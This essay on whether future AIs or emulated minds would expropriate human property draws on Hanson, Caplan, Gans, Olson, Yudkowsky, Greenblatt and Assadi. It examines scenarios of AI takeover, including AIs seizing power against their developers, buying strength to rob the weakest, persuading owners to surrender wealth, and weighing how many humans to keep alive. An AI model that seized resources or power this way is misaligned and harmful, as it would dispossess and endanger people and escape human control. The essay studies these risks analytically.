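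Finally, nearly every worker expects to grow old. A 35-year-old who votes to strip pensioners of their savings is voting for a rule that will apply to her at 70. Hanson expects ems to face something similar. After a career that would feel to them like a century or two, their minds would become too inflexible to compete, and they could retire to run at a slower speed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* shows how cheap that could be. If a year at normal speed costs $100 in computer time, an em could run at a thousandth of the speed for 10 cents a year, which a 1% return on $10 would cover for ever. It would experience one week in about 20 years. Such an em would need the economy to honour its tiny investment for a very long time, and so would every working em that plans to retire this way.

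Other AIs might have a similar reason if they expected newer systems to replace them and, as Assadi argues in AXRP's *48* (2026), feared that they could be next. But ems could protect retired ems and still take everything from humans. Human workers can't easily single out the old in this way, because they will be old themselves one day. Ems will never become human, so they could expropriate humans without risking their own retirement, as long as they trusted one another not to expropriate retired ems next.

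### Where protection fails today

Some older people lose what they own even with courts, votes and families behind them. AARP, the American association for older people, estimated in *The Scope of Elder Financial Exploitation* (2023) that theft and fraud cost Americans over 60 about $28.3 billion a year. Most of these losses are never reported to the police, so the estimate depends on assumptions about unreported cases. People in the same age group reported nearly $5 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. AARP estimated that people the victims knew, such as relatives, friends and carers, took $20.3 billion of the $28.3 billion, and strangers took the other $8 billion.

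Closeness keeps most children from taking their parents' money, but it also gives a dishonest child access to the bank password. An owner who let an AI system run her finances would be exposed in the same way.

When a judge finds that an adult can no longer manage her own affairs, the court can appoint a guardian to manage them for her. She remains the legal owner of her savings but may lose the right to spend them, sign a contract or hire a lawyer. About 1.3 million American adults live under guardianship or a similar arrangement, and guardians control at least $50 billion of their assets, according to *Beyond Guardianship* (National Council on Disability, 2018). These figures are estimates, because many courts keep poor records.

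Most guardians are relatives, and many do the job honestly, but nobody knows how many do not. For *Guardianships* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office looked for cases of abuse and found hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia. In 20 closed cases it examined, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about $34,000 each. Rachel Aviv's *How the Elderly Lose Their Rights* (The New Yorker, 2017) describes a retired couple near Las Vegas whose court-appointed guardian arrived at their door, moved them into a care home and sold their belongings. Their daughter found out afterwards. The guardian was later sentenced to 16 to 40 years in prison, but only after she had spent years using her legal powers against the people in her care.

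Courts appoint guardians for people who can't manage their money, judging them by what other people can do. If AIs ran the courts and no human could follow the economy, a court might find that every human needed a guardian. Humans would then still legally own their wealth, but their guardians would control it.

Inflation and broken promises take more from retirees than guardians do. Many private pensions in the United States pay a fixed number of dollars. After 20 years of 3% inflation, a pension of $2,000 a month would buy what $1,107 buys today. Social Security payments rise with prices, and increased by 8.7% for 2023 after a year of unusually high inflation. The difference is partly political, because retirees can vote against members of Congress but not against a former employer. Hanson's reader made a similar point about AIs, suggesting that hyperinflation could wipe out all the wealth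 humans had carried over from the old economy.

Pensions get cut when whoever owes them runs out of money. Detroit's 2014 bankruptcy plan reduced the monthly pensions of its retired office and maintenance staff by 4.5% and ended their yearly increases. Police and firefighters kept their basic pensions but lost part of the increases. A few years earlier, some retirees in Central Falls, a small city in Rhode Island, had lost up to 55%. Detroit's retirees lost less than some of the city's other creditors, who lost most of what they were owed, because the state, several foundations and the city's art museum had put together more than $800 million to limit the pension cuts. Retirees had sympathy and votes, which human creditors of an AI economy might lack.

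Theft from older people is still small compared with what they own. AARP's figure of $28.3 billion a year is about 0.05% of the wealth of households headed by someone over 70, and an even smaller share of what everyone over 60 owns. At that rate, a group of owners would lose 1% of its wealth over a 20-year retirement and 40% over a thousand years, which is about how long ems would live through in one human year. The em economy would also double every month, so returns would replace such losses many times over, but they could not make up for a single event in which the owners lost everything.

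### A hundred generations in a year

Caplan's objection to Hanson concerns that event. Suppose that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. In one human year, Caplan writes, ems experience millennia, and he puts the chance of expropriation at around 40% per human year. That figure implies about a hundred em generations in the year. The chance that humans keep their property through one generation is 0.995, so the chance that they lose it at some point in the year is

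1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

At the same rate, the risk would be 63% over two years and 99% over ten. A human who was 30 when the first em started work could expect to lose everything well before 40.

A half-percent chance of expropriation per generation is lower than anything in human history would justify. With 30-year generations, it means one expropriation every 6,000 years on average, which is longer than people have kept written records. Keeping the yearly risk down to 10% would require a risk of about 0.1% per generation, or one expropriation in more than 28,000 years, and no legal system has lasted even a tenth that long.

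The number of generations is easier to dispute. At a thousand times human speed, ems would live through about a thousand years in one human year, so a hundred generations would have to last ten years each. That is short for a human generation, and even shorter for ems with careers of a century or more.

| Length of an em generation | Generations per human year | Yearly risk at 0.5% per generation | Risk per generation that keeps the yearly risk to 10% |
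|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 30 years | 33 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% | 1% |

With ordinary human generations the yearly risk falls to 15%, which is still high, so this correction weakens Caplan's argument without defeating it. A generation may also be the wrong unit, because copies of the same thousand people might live indefinitely and need not forget their agreements every 30 years as families do. Seizing farms or power stations would also take physical work, and faster thinking does not make lorries move faster.

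In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but said Caplan had taken him to be offering more reassurance than he could. He distinguished having a reasonable hope from telling people not to worry, and said that even if humans survived the em era, which he expected to last a year or two, he could say little about what would follow. Writing again for Econlib, Caplan said his argument implied that humans were likely to be wiped out about a year into Hanson's scenario, and asked whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson later listed three substantive objections from Caplan, and expropriation was not among them.

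His December 2016 chapter comes closer to an answer. He says there that the main long-run danger to humans is wars and revolutions among ems, and that slow em retirees would face similar risks and so would help humans keep em civilisation stable. This gives humans allies but does not reduce the danger. An em that runs at human speed lives through as many generations of faster ems as a human does, and according to Slate Star Codex, a very slow one would probably die in a nuclear war after a few minutes of its own time.

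Caplan's formula also assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a peaceful generation tells us nothing about the next one. This is unlikely to be true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ems' institutions are sound, in which case they never expropriate anyone, and a 10% chance that they are unsound, with a 5% risk in every generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%. Over a hundred generations, however, the chance of expropriation is

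0.1 × (1 − 0.95^100) ≈ 0.10

The overall risk would stay at about 10% no matter how many years passed, because humans who survived the first year would almost certainly be living under sound institutions. For any given initial risk, uncertainty about how safe the ems are therefore makes the long-run danger smaller than Caplan's calculation suggests.

The risk can also change over time. Hanson hopes that contract law becomes harder to break as it ages, which would make the risk fall. If the risk per generation started at 0.5% and halved every ten generations, the total risk would be only 7%, nearly all of it in the first human year. Caplan expects the risk to rise, because ems would drift away from humans who owned most of the wealth, were vastly outnumbered and contributed nothing to the economy. If it rose steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over the hundred generations in a human year, the risk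 for that year would be 63%. In human history, some property rules have grown stronger with age, while some rentier classes have lost their incomes after centuries of security.

Caplan does not expect ems to expropriate anyone. He thinks employers would choose to copy the most docile and hard-working people, and that AIs with such robot-like minds would leave humans in charge of business and politics. His calculation applies only if AIs are as proud and quarrelsome as ordinary people, as he believes Hanson's analogies require them to be. On this view, whether humans keep their property would depend mainly on the character of the AIs, whereas Hanson argued in 2009 that shared law mattered more.

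## When does a profit-seeking agent gain more by taking than by trading?

An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, whether a person, a company or an AI system. Even an agent that cares nothing for the law or its victims may leave property alone, because robbing a trading partner ends the trade. Whether it gains more by taking than by trading depends heavily on what the other party has to offer.

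### The take-or-trade rule

An agent that cares only about its own gain should take if

pV − C > T

Here p is the chance that the seizure succeeds, V is what the property is worth to the agent, C is the cost of trying, and T is the present value of the trade the agent would lose. C includes any punishment and any harm from others who fear they will be the next victims. If the trade is worth 3 a year forever and the discount rate is 5%, T is 3 / 0.05 = 60, the lump sum that would earn 3 a year in interest.

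Suppose the property is worth 100, the chance of success is 0.8 and the cost is 30. Taking brings in 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 on average, which is less than the 60 from trading (T), so the agent gains more by continuing to trade. If trade brings in only 0.5 a year, T falls to 10 and the agent gains much more by taking. The two are equal when trade brings in 2.5 a year. The first row of the table shows the first case, and each later row changes one number in it, except the last, which changes both the chance of success and the cost.

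| Case | pV − C | T | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3 a year | 50 | 60 | Trade |
| Trade worth 0.5 a year | 50 | 10 | Take |
| Trade worth 3 at first, shrinking 5% a year | 50 | 30 | Take |
| Discount rate of 10% | 50 | 30 | Take |
| Chance of success 0.5 | 20 | 60 | Trade |
| Chance of success 0.99, cost 5 | 94 | 60 | Take |

The third row resembles the position of workers who are becoming obsolete. Their services are still worth 3 a year, but an agent that looks ahead already gains by robbing them. The last row shows what might happen with a more capable AI, which would probably succeed more often and at lower cost. It would also need less from humans, so T would fall too.

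The rule compares taking now with never taking. An agent can also trade this year and take in ten years, when it is stronger and its partner has less to sell. Profitable trade today therefore shows only that taking is not yet more profitable, although the delay gives owners time to make theft harder.

People who live only from what they own are also vulnerable because someone who took their property would lose nothing by ending the relationship. A retired landlord supplies a building but does no work, so a tenant who seized it would still have the use of it and would stop paying rent. Similarly, a seller who could take his customers' investments would not need the sales those investments pay for. T counts only what force cannot obtain, such as skill, knowledge or willing cooperation. If human labor is obsolete, T is close to zero, and in the first case above taking would be profitable unless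 it cost more than 80. Owners would have to rely on making theft difficult or expensive.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have something worth trading, because of comparative advantage. This is the economist David Ricardo's finding that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries.

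| Hours of work needed | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Sylvania is slower at making both, but its disadvantage is smaller in hot dogs, so it saves time by specializing in them.

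Ricardo's result compares trade with no trade, not with robbery. Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania. If owning Sylvania's fields would save it two hours, it would gain more by taking them, before subtracting what it would lose in a war. Yudkowsky makes this point about the Americas, where trade with the inhabitants was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the inhabitants' land.

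Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Horses kept some comparative advantage after the car arrived, but the work most of them could do was worth less than their feed. The same could happen to people. Competition pushes a worker's wage down to the cost of using a machine that can do the job, which may be less than a human needs to survive (Korinek 2021).

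Ricardo's example also assumes a fixed number of workers in each country. Freedonia buys hot dogs from Sylvania because its own workers have limited hours. If it could build another worker for less than it costs to feed a Sylvanian, it could put the food, or the field that grew it, to better use. Comparative advantage therefore gives people little protection if machines can copy their labor. It protects human owners better while AIs still depend on human skills that they cannot cheaply reproduce.

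### An economy run by strength

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy without the secure property rights that most economic models assume. This "jungle" has a fixed stock of goods and agents ranked by strength, who cannot form alliances. A stronger agent can always take anything from a weaker one, and loses nothing by doing so. In the rule above, p is 1 and both C and T are 0, so an agent takes whatever it wants from anyone weaker.

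The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker agent. One equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses the bundle of goods it likes best, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. If there are as many houses as agents and each agent can use only one, the strongest gets its favorite house and the weakest gets the one left over.

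Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions, this outcome is the only equilibrium and is efficient, meaning that no other division of the goods would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Economists prove much the same thing about competitive markets. Part of the purpose of the jungle model was to show how little such a proof establishes about fairness, since even an economy in which one agent owns everything can be efficient.

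The weak keep something in this model because each agent can consume only a limited amount. Piccione and Rubinstein note that without this limit, the strongest agent gets everything. The limit is reasonable for food and beds but, they admit, less so for wealth, which people also want for status and influence. An AI's goals might have no such limit.

The assumption that taking by force uses no resources is more plausible than it looks. Rubinstein points out in his closing remarks to the paper that if both sides know who is stronger, the weaker one may hand over its goods without a fight. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a later book chapter also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, include rank, seniority, charm and rhetoric among the kinds of power that move goods from one person to another. An AI that could persuade owners to give up their property would have little need for physical force.

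The assumption that agents cannot form alliances is harder to defend, because police forces, courts and armies are all alliances of people who are individually weaker than the strongest criminal. The jungle model shows what happens without such protection, but not whether a stronger agent could overcome it.

### Why a superior AI might hold back

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Joshua Gans (2018) added an AI to the jungle model. The AI is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans start with most of the resources and have strengths between 0 and 1. To let the AI take from all of them at once, Gans used an extension of the original model from *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* by Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017).

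Under his Proposition 1, if the AI is stronger than every individual human and would still gain from one more unit of resources even when it already has all of them, the only equilibrium is one in which it owns everything. This result does not require the AI to be hostile or humans to be helpless.

Gans argues that the second condition can hold for an AI that makes paperclips, even though paperclips can't be made from wheat, because the AI could invest in research that lets it use more kinds of material. It would keep investing as long as each unit of resources spent on research made more than one additional unit usable.

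The first condition is also open to question, because a new AI would begin with no power to take anything. Gans therefore lets it buy strength. It takes from the weakest people first and uses the proceeds to become strong enough to rob the next weakest. It goes on as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the extra strength needed to take them. Suppose that resources are spread evenly and total 1, and that reaching strength y costs 0.8y². The AI's gain is

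y − 0.8y²

The AI's gain, y − 0.8y², is highest at y = 0.625, so it robs only the weakest 62.5% of people. If strength costs half as much, the gain becomes y − 0.4y², which is still rising at y = 1, so the AI takes everything.

Gans then argues that the paperclip AI might choose not to gain power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, much as a firm hires specialists, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Once switched on, this specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI, would have a different goal, and could take the paperclip AI's resources. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it is better off never switching the specialist on. It faces the same control problem with the specialist that humans face with it. The paperclip AI can safely employ research specialists, because they have no power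 to take its resources.

If this is right, the AI has to get everything it uses through voluntary trade. Gans considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might be better than people at giving the right goal to a specialist AI it creates. He replies that the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough power, so it would keep using resources the paperclip AI wanted.

Gans is less sure whether a single AI could grow more powerful while keeping its own goal. Such an AI would have no dangerous specialist to fear and would again be free to take everything. He leaves this question to AI researchers. This is the weakest point of his argument, because an AI might gain power just by running more copies of itself on more chips, and the copies might share its goal. His argument also doesn't rule out people giving an AI power. A government could build a specialist in force, or give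 an existing system control of an army, and that system would have power from the start.

### Roving and stationary bandits

In the jungle, the stock of goods is fixed, but taking is less attractive when people stop producing what others will steal. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) uses this to explain why powerful rulers often leave their subjects with property. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so the people he robs have no reason to plant another crop. A stationary bandit stays and takes a regular share as a tax. He gets more over time by leaving people enough to make work and saving worthwhile, and by keeping other thieves away.

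Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also used his army against bandits and defeated the force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

A stationary bandit's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Olson shows that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that will yield less in tax during his reign than it is worth today. If an asset is worth 100 and yields 3 a year in tax, a ruler who ignores interest gains more by taxing it only if he expects to rule for at least 34 years. A ruler who may fall next year has the same incentive to confiscate as a roving bandit.

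This part of Olson's theory could favor human owners, since an AI that expected to run indefinitely might plan further ahead than any king. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it within a year would be more dangerous. Owners would find it hard to trust either AI's promises. Olson points out that nobody can enforce an absolute ruler's promise to respect property, because the ruler can overrule any judge. The same would be true of an AI with that much power.

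A ruler's restraint also depends on his subjects' work. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. He says hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. People whose labor is obsolete would be in the same position. A ruler would want to protect the machines and AIs that produced the taxable income, but he could take their human owners' shares without reducing output.

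A profit-seeking agent might hesitate to seize the owners' wealth if growth depended on their savings. People who fear confiscation spend their money or hide it, and the economy then builds fewer machines. But if AIs managed investment and put the returns into new machines, output could keep growing after the human owners had lost everything. The effect on other investors, who might be AIs, would matter more.

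Olson assumes that a stationary bandit behaves like a profit-maximizing business. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Stalin and Mao did not, even though both ruled for decades and could have profited from their subjects' prosperity. A powerful AI with a goal other than profit might not follow Olson's logic either, and it could be more or less generous than a profit-seeking one.

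### Small savings and paper claims

Owning little may protect people from being robbed individually, but not from being robbed in bulk. A family with $200 in the bank is safe from a thief who would have to spend $500 to reach its account. But an attack on a bank's records, or a change in the law, can reach millions of accounts at once. If either costs $1 billion, has an 80% chance of success and would take $200 from each person, it breaks even on average at 6.25 million people, assuming that no trade is lost. The poorer half of American households own only about 2% of household wealth, but that is still roughly $3.5 trillion.

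Because wealth is concentrated, a thief could also exempt the poorer half of households and still get 98% of the total. A small reason to exempt them would be enough, such as wanting to avoid riots or to have some humans on its side. The couple with $307,400 might not be exempt, since the median family has less.

The kind of wealth the couple own matters as well as the amount. Olson distinguishes possessions, which people can have under anarchy, from property, which exists only where society enforces a claim. The couple's $77,400 in stock is property in this sense, so if enforcement ended, the shares would be worthless both to them and to anyone who took them.

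This weakens the motive to seize paper claims by violence, because a war that destroyed the courts would also make the claims worthless. A thief who wanted the shares would do better to change the name on the register and leave the rest of the legal system working. But an AI that already ran a company's factories would not need the shares, because it could stop paying dividends and keep the output. For that AI, C would be little more than the legal penalty, so the owners' safety would depend almost entirely on whether someone could make the company pay.

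Land, energy and materials, unlike shares, keep their value to a thief when the law collapses. A solar farm makes electricity for whoever holds it, and a copper mine yields copper without a valid deed. This makes these assets more worth taking, but they can also be harder to take. To seize a house, someone has to remove the people living in it, whereas shares can become worthless without anyone going near their owners.

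Moving money from shares into land would not necessarily make human owners safer. A farm would be the better choice if courts were likely to fail but nobody wanted the land. But if the AIs wanted to cover the countryside with solar panels, the farm would be among the first things worth seizing.

### Outbid for land and energy

Even if nobody steals land or energy, richer buyers can outbid human owners for them. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the example of houses with a sea view and points out that the problem is worst when both sides want the same things. If the richer buyers prefer mountains, they won't compete for the coast, so on this point humans should hope that AIs have different tastes.

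Piccione and Rubinstein's paper describes a chief who wants only gold and owns all the houses, which merchants bid for. The richest merchant gets his favorite house, the second richest chooses next, and so on. If the order of wealth is the same as the order of strength, the merchants end up in the same houses as they would in the jungle, but in the market they pay the chief.

For goods in fixed supply, a group's share of wealth therefore matters more than its absolute wealth. If humans and AIs spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, and all land goes to the highest bidder, humans get a share of the land equal to their share of wealth. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, or 1.9 hectares for each of eight billion people. With 1% of all wealth, humans could afford about 190 square meters each, less than the area of a tennis court. With 0.01%, they could afford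 1.9 square meters each, about the size of a single bed. They might still own far more computers and clothes than anyone does today.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) worry about a "Malthusian destiny", named after Malthus, who feared that population would outrun the food supply. Machine labor can make both workers and machines plentiful, which speeds up growth until something else runs short. They call this the "Return of Scarcity", according to *AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a commentary on their work. Competition for land drives up its price, human wages fall in real terms, and the owners of resources that cannot be reproduced collect all the gains. Korinek (2021) identifies land and energy as the main such resources in the long run.

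Landowners gain here, and some of them are people. In a free market, nobody can force a homeowner to sell, and the couple's $230,000 of home equity would rise with the price of land. A tenant with the same amount in shares would depend on her returns rising faster than her rent and food bills. If she spent 30% of her income on food and shelter, and their cost rose tenfold while her income doubled, she would need 150% of her new income to pay for them.

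AIs that acquire resources only by trade can still make humans worse off if those humans have to bid against them. A farmer who rents his fields to an AI for solar panels may grow rich, while the families who ate his wheat pay more for bread. Gans claims that such AIs cannot make humans worse off, but between these two groups, that is true only of the people who sell to the AIs, because they can refuse.

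Hanson is more hopeful that people will be able to afford to survive than that they will be able to afford a sea view. He notes that interest rates have long been high and that typical wages are far above what people need to live. Modest savings today, with secure property, could therefore support many descendants, but only if the savings grow at least as fast as the price of food and energy. For people without savings, the economists' remedy is a tax on land. Because the supply of land is fixed, the tax does not reduce it, and the government can give the proceeds to those who lost out.

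### A little sunlight

In his essay, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much more to offer. He imagines AIs building a Dyson shell, a vast structure around the Sun that captures all its light. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so the AIs would lose that fraction of their energy if they left a gap to let sunlight reach it. Bernard Arnault, who heads the luxury group LVMH, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

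Yudkowsky argues that humanity could not buy the sunlight either. He compares this to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if the cookie were worth that much to Arnault, he would buy one from someone who charged less. To buy the sunlight, humans would have to use it to make something that AIs valued more than what the AIs could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could.

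An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would not need all of the Sun's energy, just as a jungle agent with a limited appetite does not take everything. Yudkowsky doubts that all AIs would be so easily satisfied. He says that if a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that keep working at hard problems, and one very ambitious AI is enough to use up the sunlight that the less ambitious ones leave.

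The reply is that a low cost does matter if the AIs care about humans at all. The take-or-trade rule assumed an agent with no such concern. If K is the value that the agent puts on not harming its victims, it should take if

pV − C > T + K

When V is 4.5 parts in ten billion of the agent's income, a tiny K is enough to change the decision. One of Yudkowsky's readers noted that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity. Another put the total at about $100 million, more than a million times $77, so someone who expected him to spare a little for those in need would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that Arnault chose the causes he gives to, and that humanity would be one of countless causes an AI could choose. One reader imagined a future AI asking why it should save an Earth for humans when earlier AI models could ask for the same. A reader on the other side remarked that people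 would be asking to keep something they already had, which seems easier to grant than a gift.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In his essay, he argues only against the idea that the size of the solar system would save humanity by itself. If an AI did care about people, he says, it could keep all of them alive on about 800 gigawatts, since a human body runs on 100 watts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The main disagreement is over whether AIs would care about people even slightly.

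Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how much AIs would lose by keeping humans alive, assuming they had already seized power against their developers' wishes. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He sees about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to accept that loss. Training might have given them some concern for people, or they might expect to meet other beings, such as aliens, who would reward them for sparing humans.

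A small motive to protect people would not always be enough. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a large loss. Several AIs racing to expand might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect people. An AI might also never get round to it, because organizations are bad at carrying out tasks that have almost no priority, even when they take few resources. Greenblatt puts the combined chance of these obstacles at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. Allowing for other dangers, including deaths during the takeover itself, he estimates that about half of all people would die and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls these estimates very speculative. One reader who shared his reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%.

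The reply is also a better reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to keep their property. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cares slightly about people might destroy the Earth's oceans and forests but keep people alive in a shelter or store them as digital copies. This could use only about a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth would take more, though he still expects less than a billionth.

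Those fractions compare what the AIs would give up with everything they could reach in the distant future. Before the AIs expand into space, human-owned power stations, mines and chip factories would make up most of what they could use. An AI would spare that property at that stage only if it were patient or cared about human property more than slightly.

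## Would AIs that own property protect human property?

Guive Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights because an AI with property of its own to lose might leave human property alone, even if it cared nothing for people. He assumes that human labor will become worthless, and his argument doesn't depend on humans being able to fight. He thinks AIs would protect human owners who do no work because most AIs would be in danger themselves once the strong began to rob the weak.

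Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading AI labs simulated tasks for training their models. Mechanize gains from fast AI progress, but his proposal would also cost AI companies money because their systems could demand wages.

### The fear of being next

A focal point is a rule that many parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. Drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road for this reason, and a driver who switched alone would crash. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that secure property is such a rule. People whose property is secure spend their time building and trading instead of guarding what they own.

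His main example is Alaska, which he says holds about $1 trillion of wealth, leaving out federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Some Americans would object out of sympathy. But Assadi thinks the main thing that protects Alaska is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so even the winners would soon find less to buy. (He cites the collapse of Russian output under War Communism, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain.)

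Assadi would give property rights to AIs whose goals stay much the same from one task to the next. He did not think the models of late 2025 had such stable goals. AIs that qualified could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts, and own land or shares. Humans could not own these AIs but could own anything else.

Suppose AIs that own property did all the work, and some of them proposed to seize everything humans owned. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi sorts future AIs into three tiers, from A (the weakest) to C (the best). If stronger AIs took the humans' savings, the A AIs would be the weakest owners left. They might still have jobs, but newer systems would eventually do those jobs better, and the A AIs would then live on their savings, as the humans had. They therefore have a reason to oppose the seizure. B AIs do too, because they would be the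 weakest owners once the A AIs were gone.

The AIs would not need human values to reason like this. Assadi points out that respect for private property isn't inborn in humans either. Hunter-gatherer bands expected good hunters to share their kills, and they mocked, shunned and sometimes killed those who refused. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but it would have to weigh that against the risk of losing what it had.

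Filan doubted that Alaska was a good guide. Alaskans work, they would put up some resistance, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. Obsolete humans would produce nothing and would resemble AIs much less than Alaskans resemble other Americans. Without those protections, their safety would depend mostly on how much the AIs feared the precedent that expropriation would set.

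### How much fear would be enough?

Suppose an AI owns property worth W and would gain g by joining a seizure of human wealth. The precedent adds a yearly risk q that the AI will later lose everything it owns. If it discounts the future at a rate d, its expected loss is

L = Wq / (q + d)

The formula adds up the chance of losing W in each future year, giving later years less weight. With W = 100, q = 1% and d = 5%, the loss is 100 × 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17. The AI gains by leaving humans alone only if g is smaller than this loss.

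| Added yearly risk (q) | Discount rate (d) | Expected loss when W is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 17 |
| 5% | 5% | 50 |
| 1% | 1% | 50 |
| 1% | 20% | 5 |

A patient AI has more reason to respect human property, because it gives more weight to the distant day when it might be robbed itself. The formula assumes that the AI's wealth, W, stays constant. If that wealth grew by 3% a year, the loss in the second row would rise from 17 to 33, because a later robbery would take more. An AI that expected to earn wages for many years could lose those too.

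The size of g depends on how much humans still own. Suppose all AIs take part and divide what they seize in proportion to their existing wealth. If humans own 10% of everything, AIs own the other 90%, and each AI gains 10/90 of what it already has, or about 11%. The table shows how much added risk would make this a bad deal at a discount rate of 5%, if the seizure itself cost nothing.

| Share of wealth that humans own | Gain to an AI that owns 100 | Added yearly risk needed to deter it |
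|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 11 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 25 | 1.7% |
| 40% | 67 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | No risk is high enough |

On these assumptions, humans are safest when they own little compared with the AIs. An AI cannot lose more than it has, so fear of setting a precedent cannot restrain AIs that would double their wealth by taking human property. Early in an automated economy, humans would still own nearly everything, so they would need some other protection, such as skills that AIs lacked or the ability to switch the AIs off. The danger is greatest if AIs stop needing people before they own much themselves. Assadi expects a long period in which AIs and people need each other, and he thinks AIs will come to own most property anyway because they'll earn more and invest it.

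The size of q depends on what the AIs conclude from the seizure. They would take it as a serious warning if new models made old ones obsolete every few years and the victims had held their property under the same law as everyone else. They would worry less if the seizure looked like a special case, or if it was gradual and the courts approved it. The seizure would also add less to the risk if AIs had already begun robbing one another. Filan worried about a chain reaction in which one AI starts to expropriate someone and the others then have less reason to hold back. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of starting. With a hundred AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is 39%, the same as in Caplan's calculation for a hundred generations of ems. Assadi found Filan's scenario somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another.

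It is harder to explain why AIs would stop others from seizing human property than why they would not seize it themselves. In the first example, stopping the seizure would be worth up to 17 to each AI, but an AI that fought for human owners would bear the burden while every other AI shared the benefit. Each might therefore leave the fighting to the others. Human societies deal with this problem by taxing everyone to pay for police and courts. The AIs would need a similar system, which they would already have if they kept the existing courts running.

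### Would AIs exempt themselves?

Filan's main objection is that AIs could clearly distinguish owners who do something useful from owners who do nothing. If they took property only from the second group, an AI with a job would be safe. Assadi replied that this safety would end once the AI's work became obsolete. It would then have savings but nothing to sell, and it would have helped establish that others could take the property of anyone in that position.

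The strength of this reply depends on how soon the AI expects to become obsolete. Suppose it is certain to lose property worth 100 when that happens. At a discount rate of 5%, that is equivalent to losing 78 today if it becomes obsolete in 5 years, 38 if in 20 years and 9 if in 50 years. If humans owned 10% of all wealth, an AI would gain by joining the seizure of their property if it expected to stay useful for more than about 45 years. AI companies now replace their models much faster than that, which favors Assadi. But the pace might slow, or an AI might expect to upgrade itself and never fall behind.

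Assadi answered that if AIs can keep upgrading themselves, perhaps humans can too. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to improve, and the brain did not evolve that way. Assadi also suggested that AIs could become obsolete even after technical progress ended, because fashions would change and the best maker of one product might be a poor maker of the next. He admitted this was speculative. An AI could also protect itself by spending all its wages before it became obsolete. It would then have few savings for anyone to seize, and so little reason to defend the savings of others.

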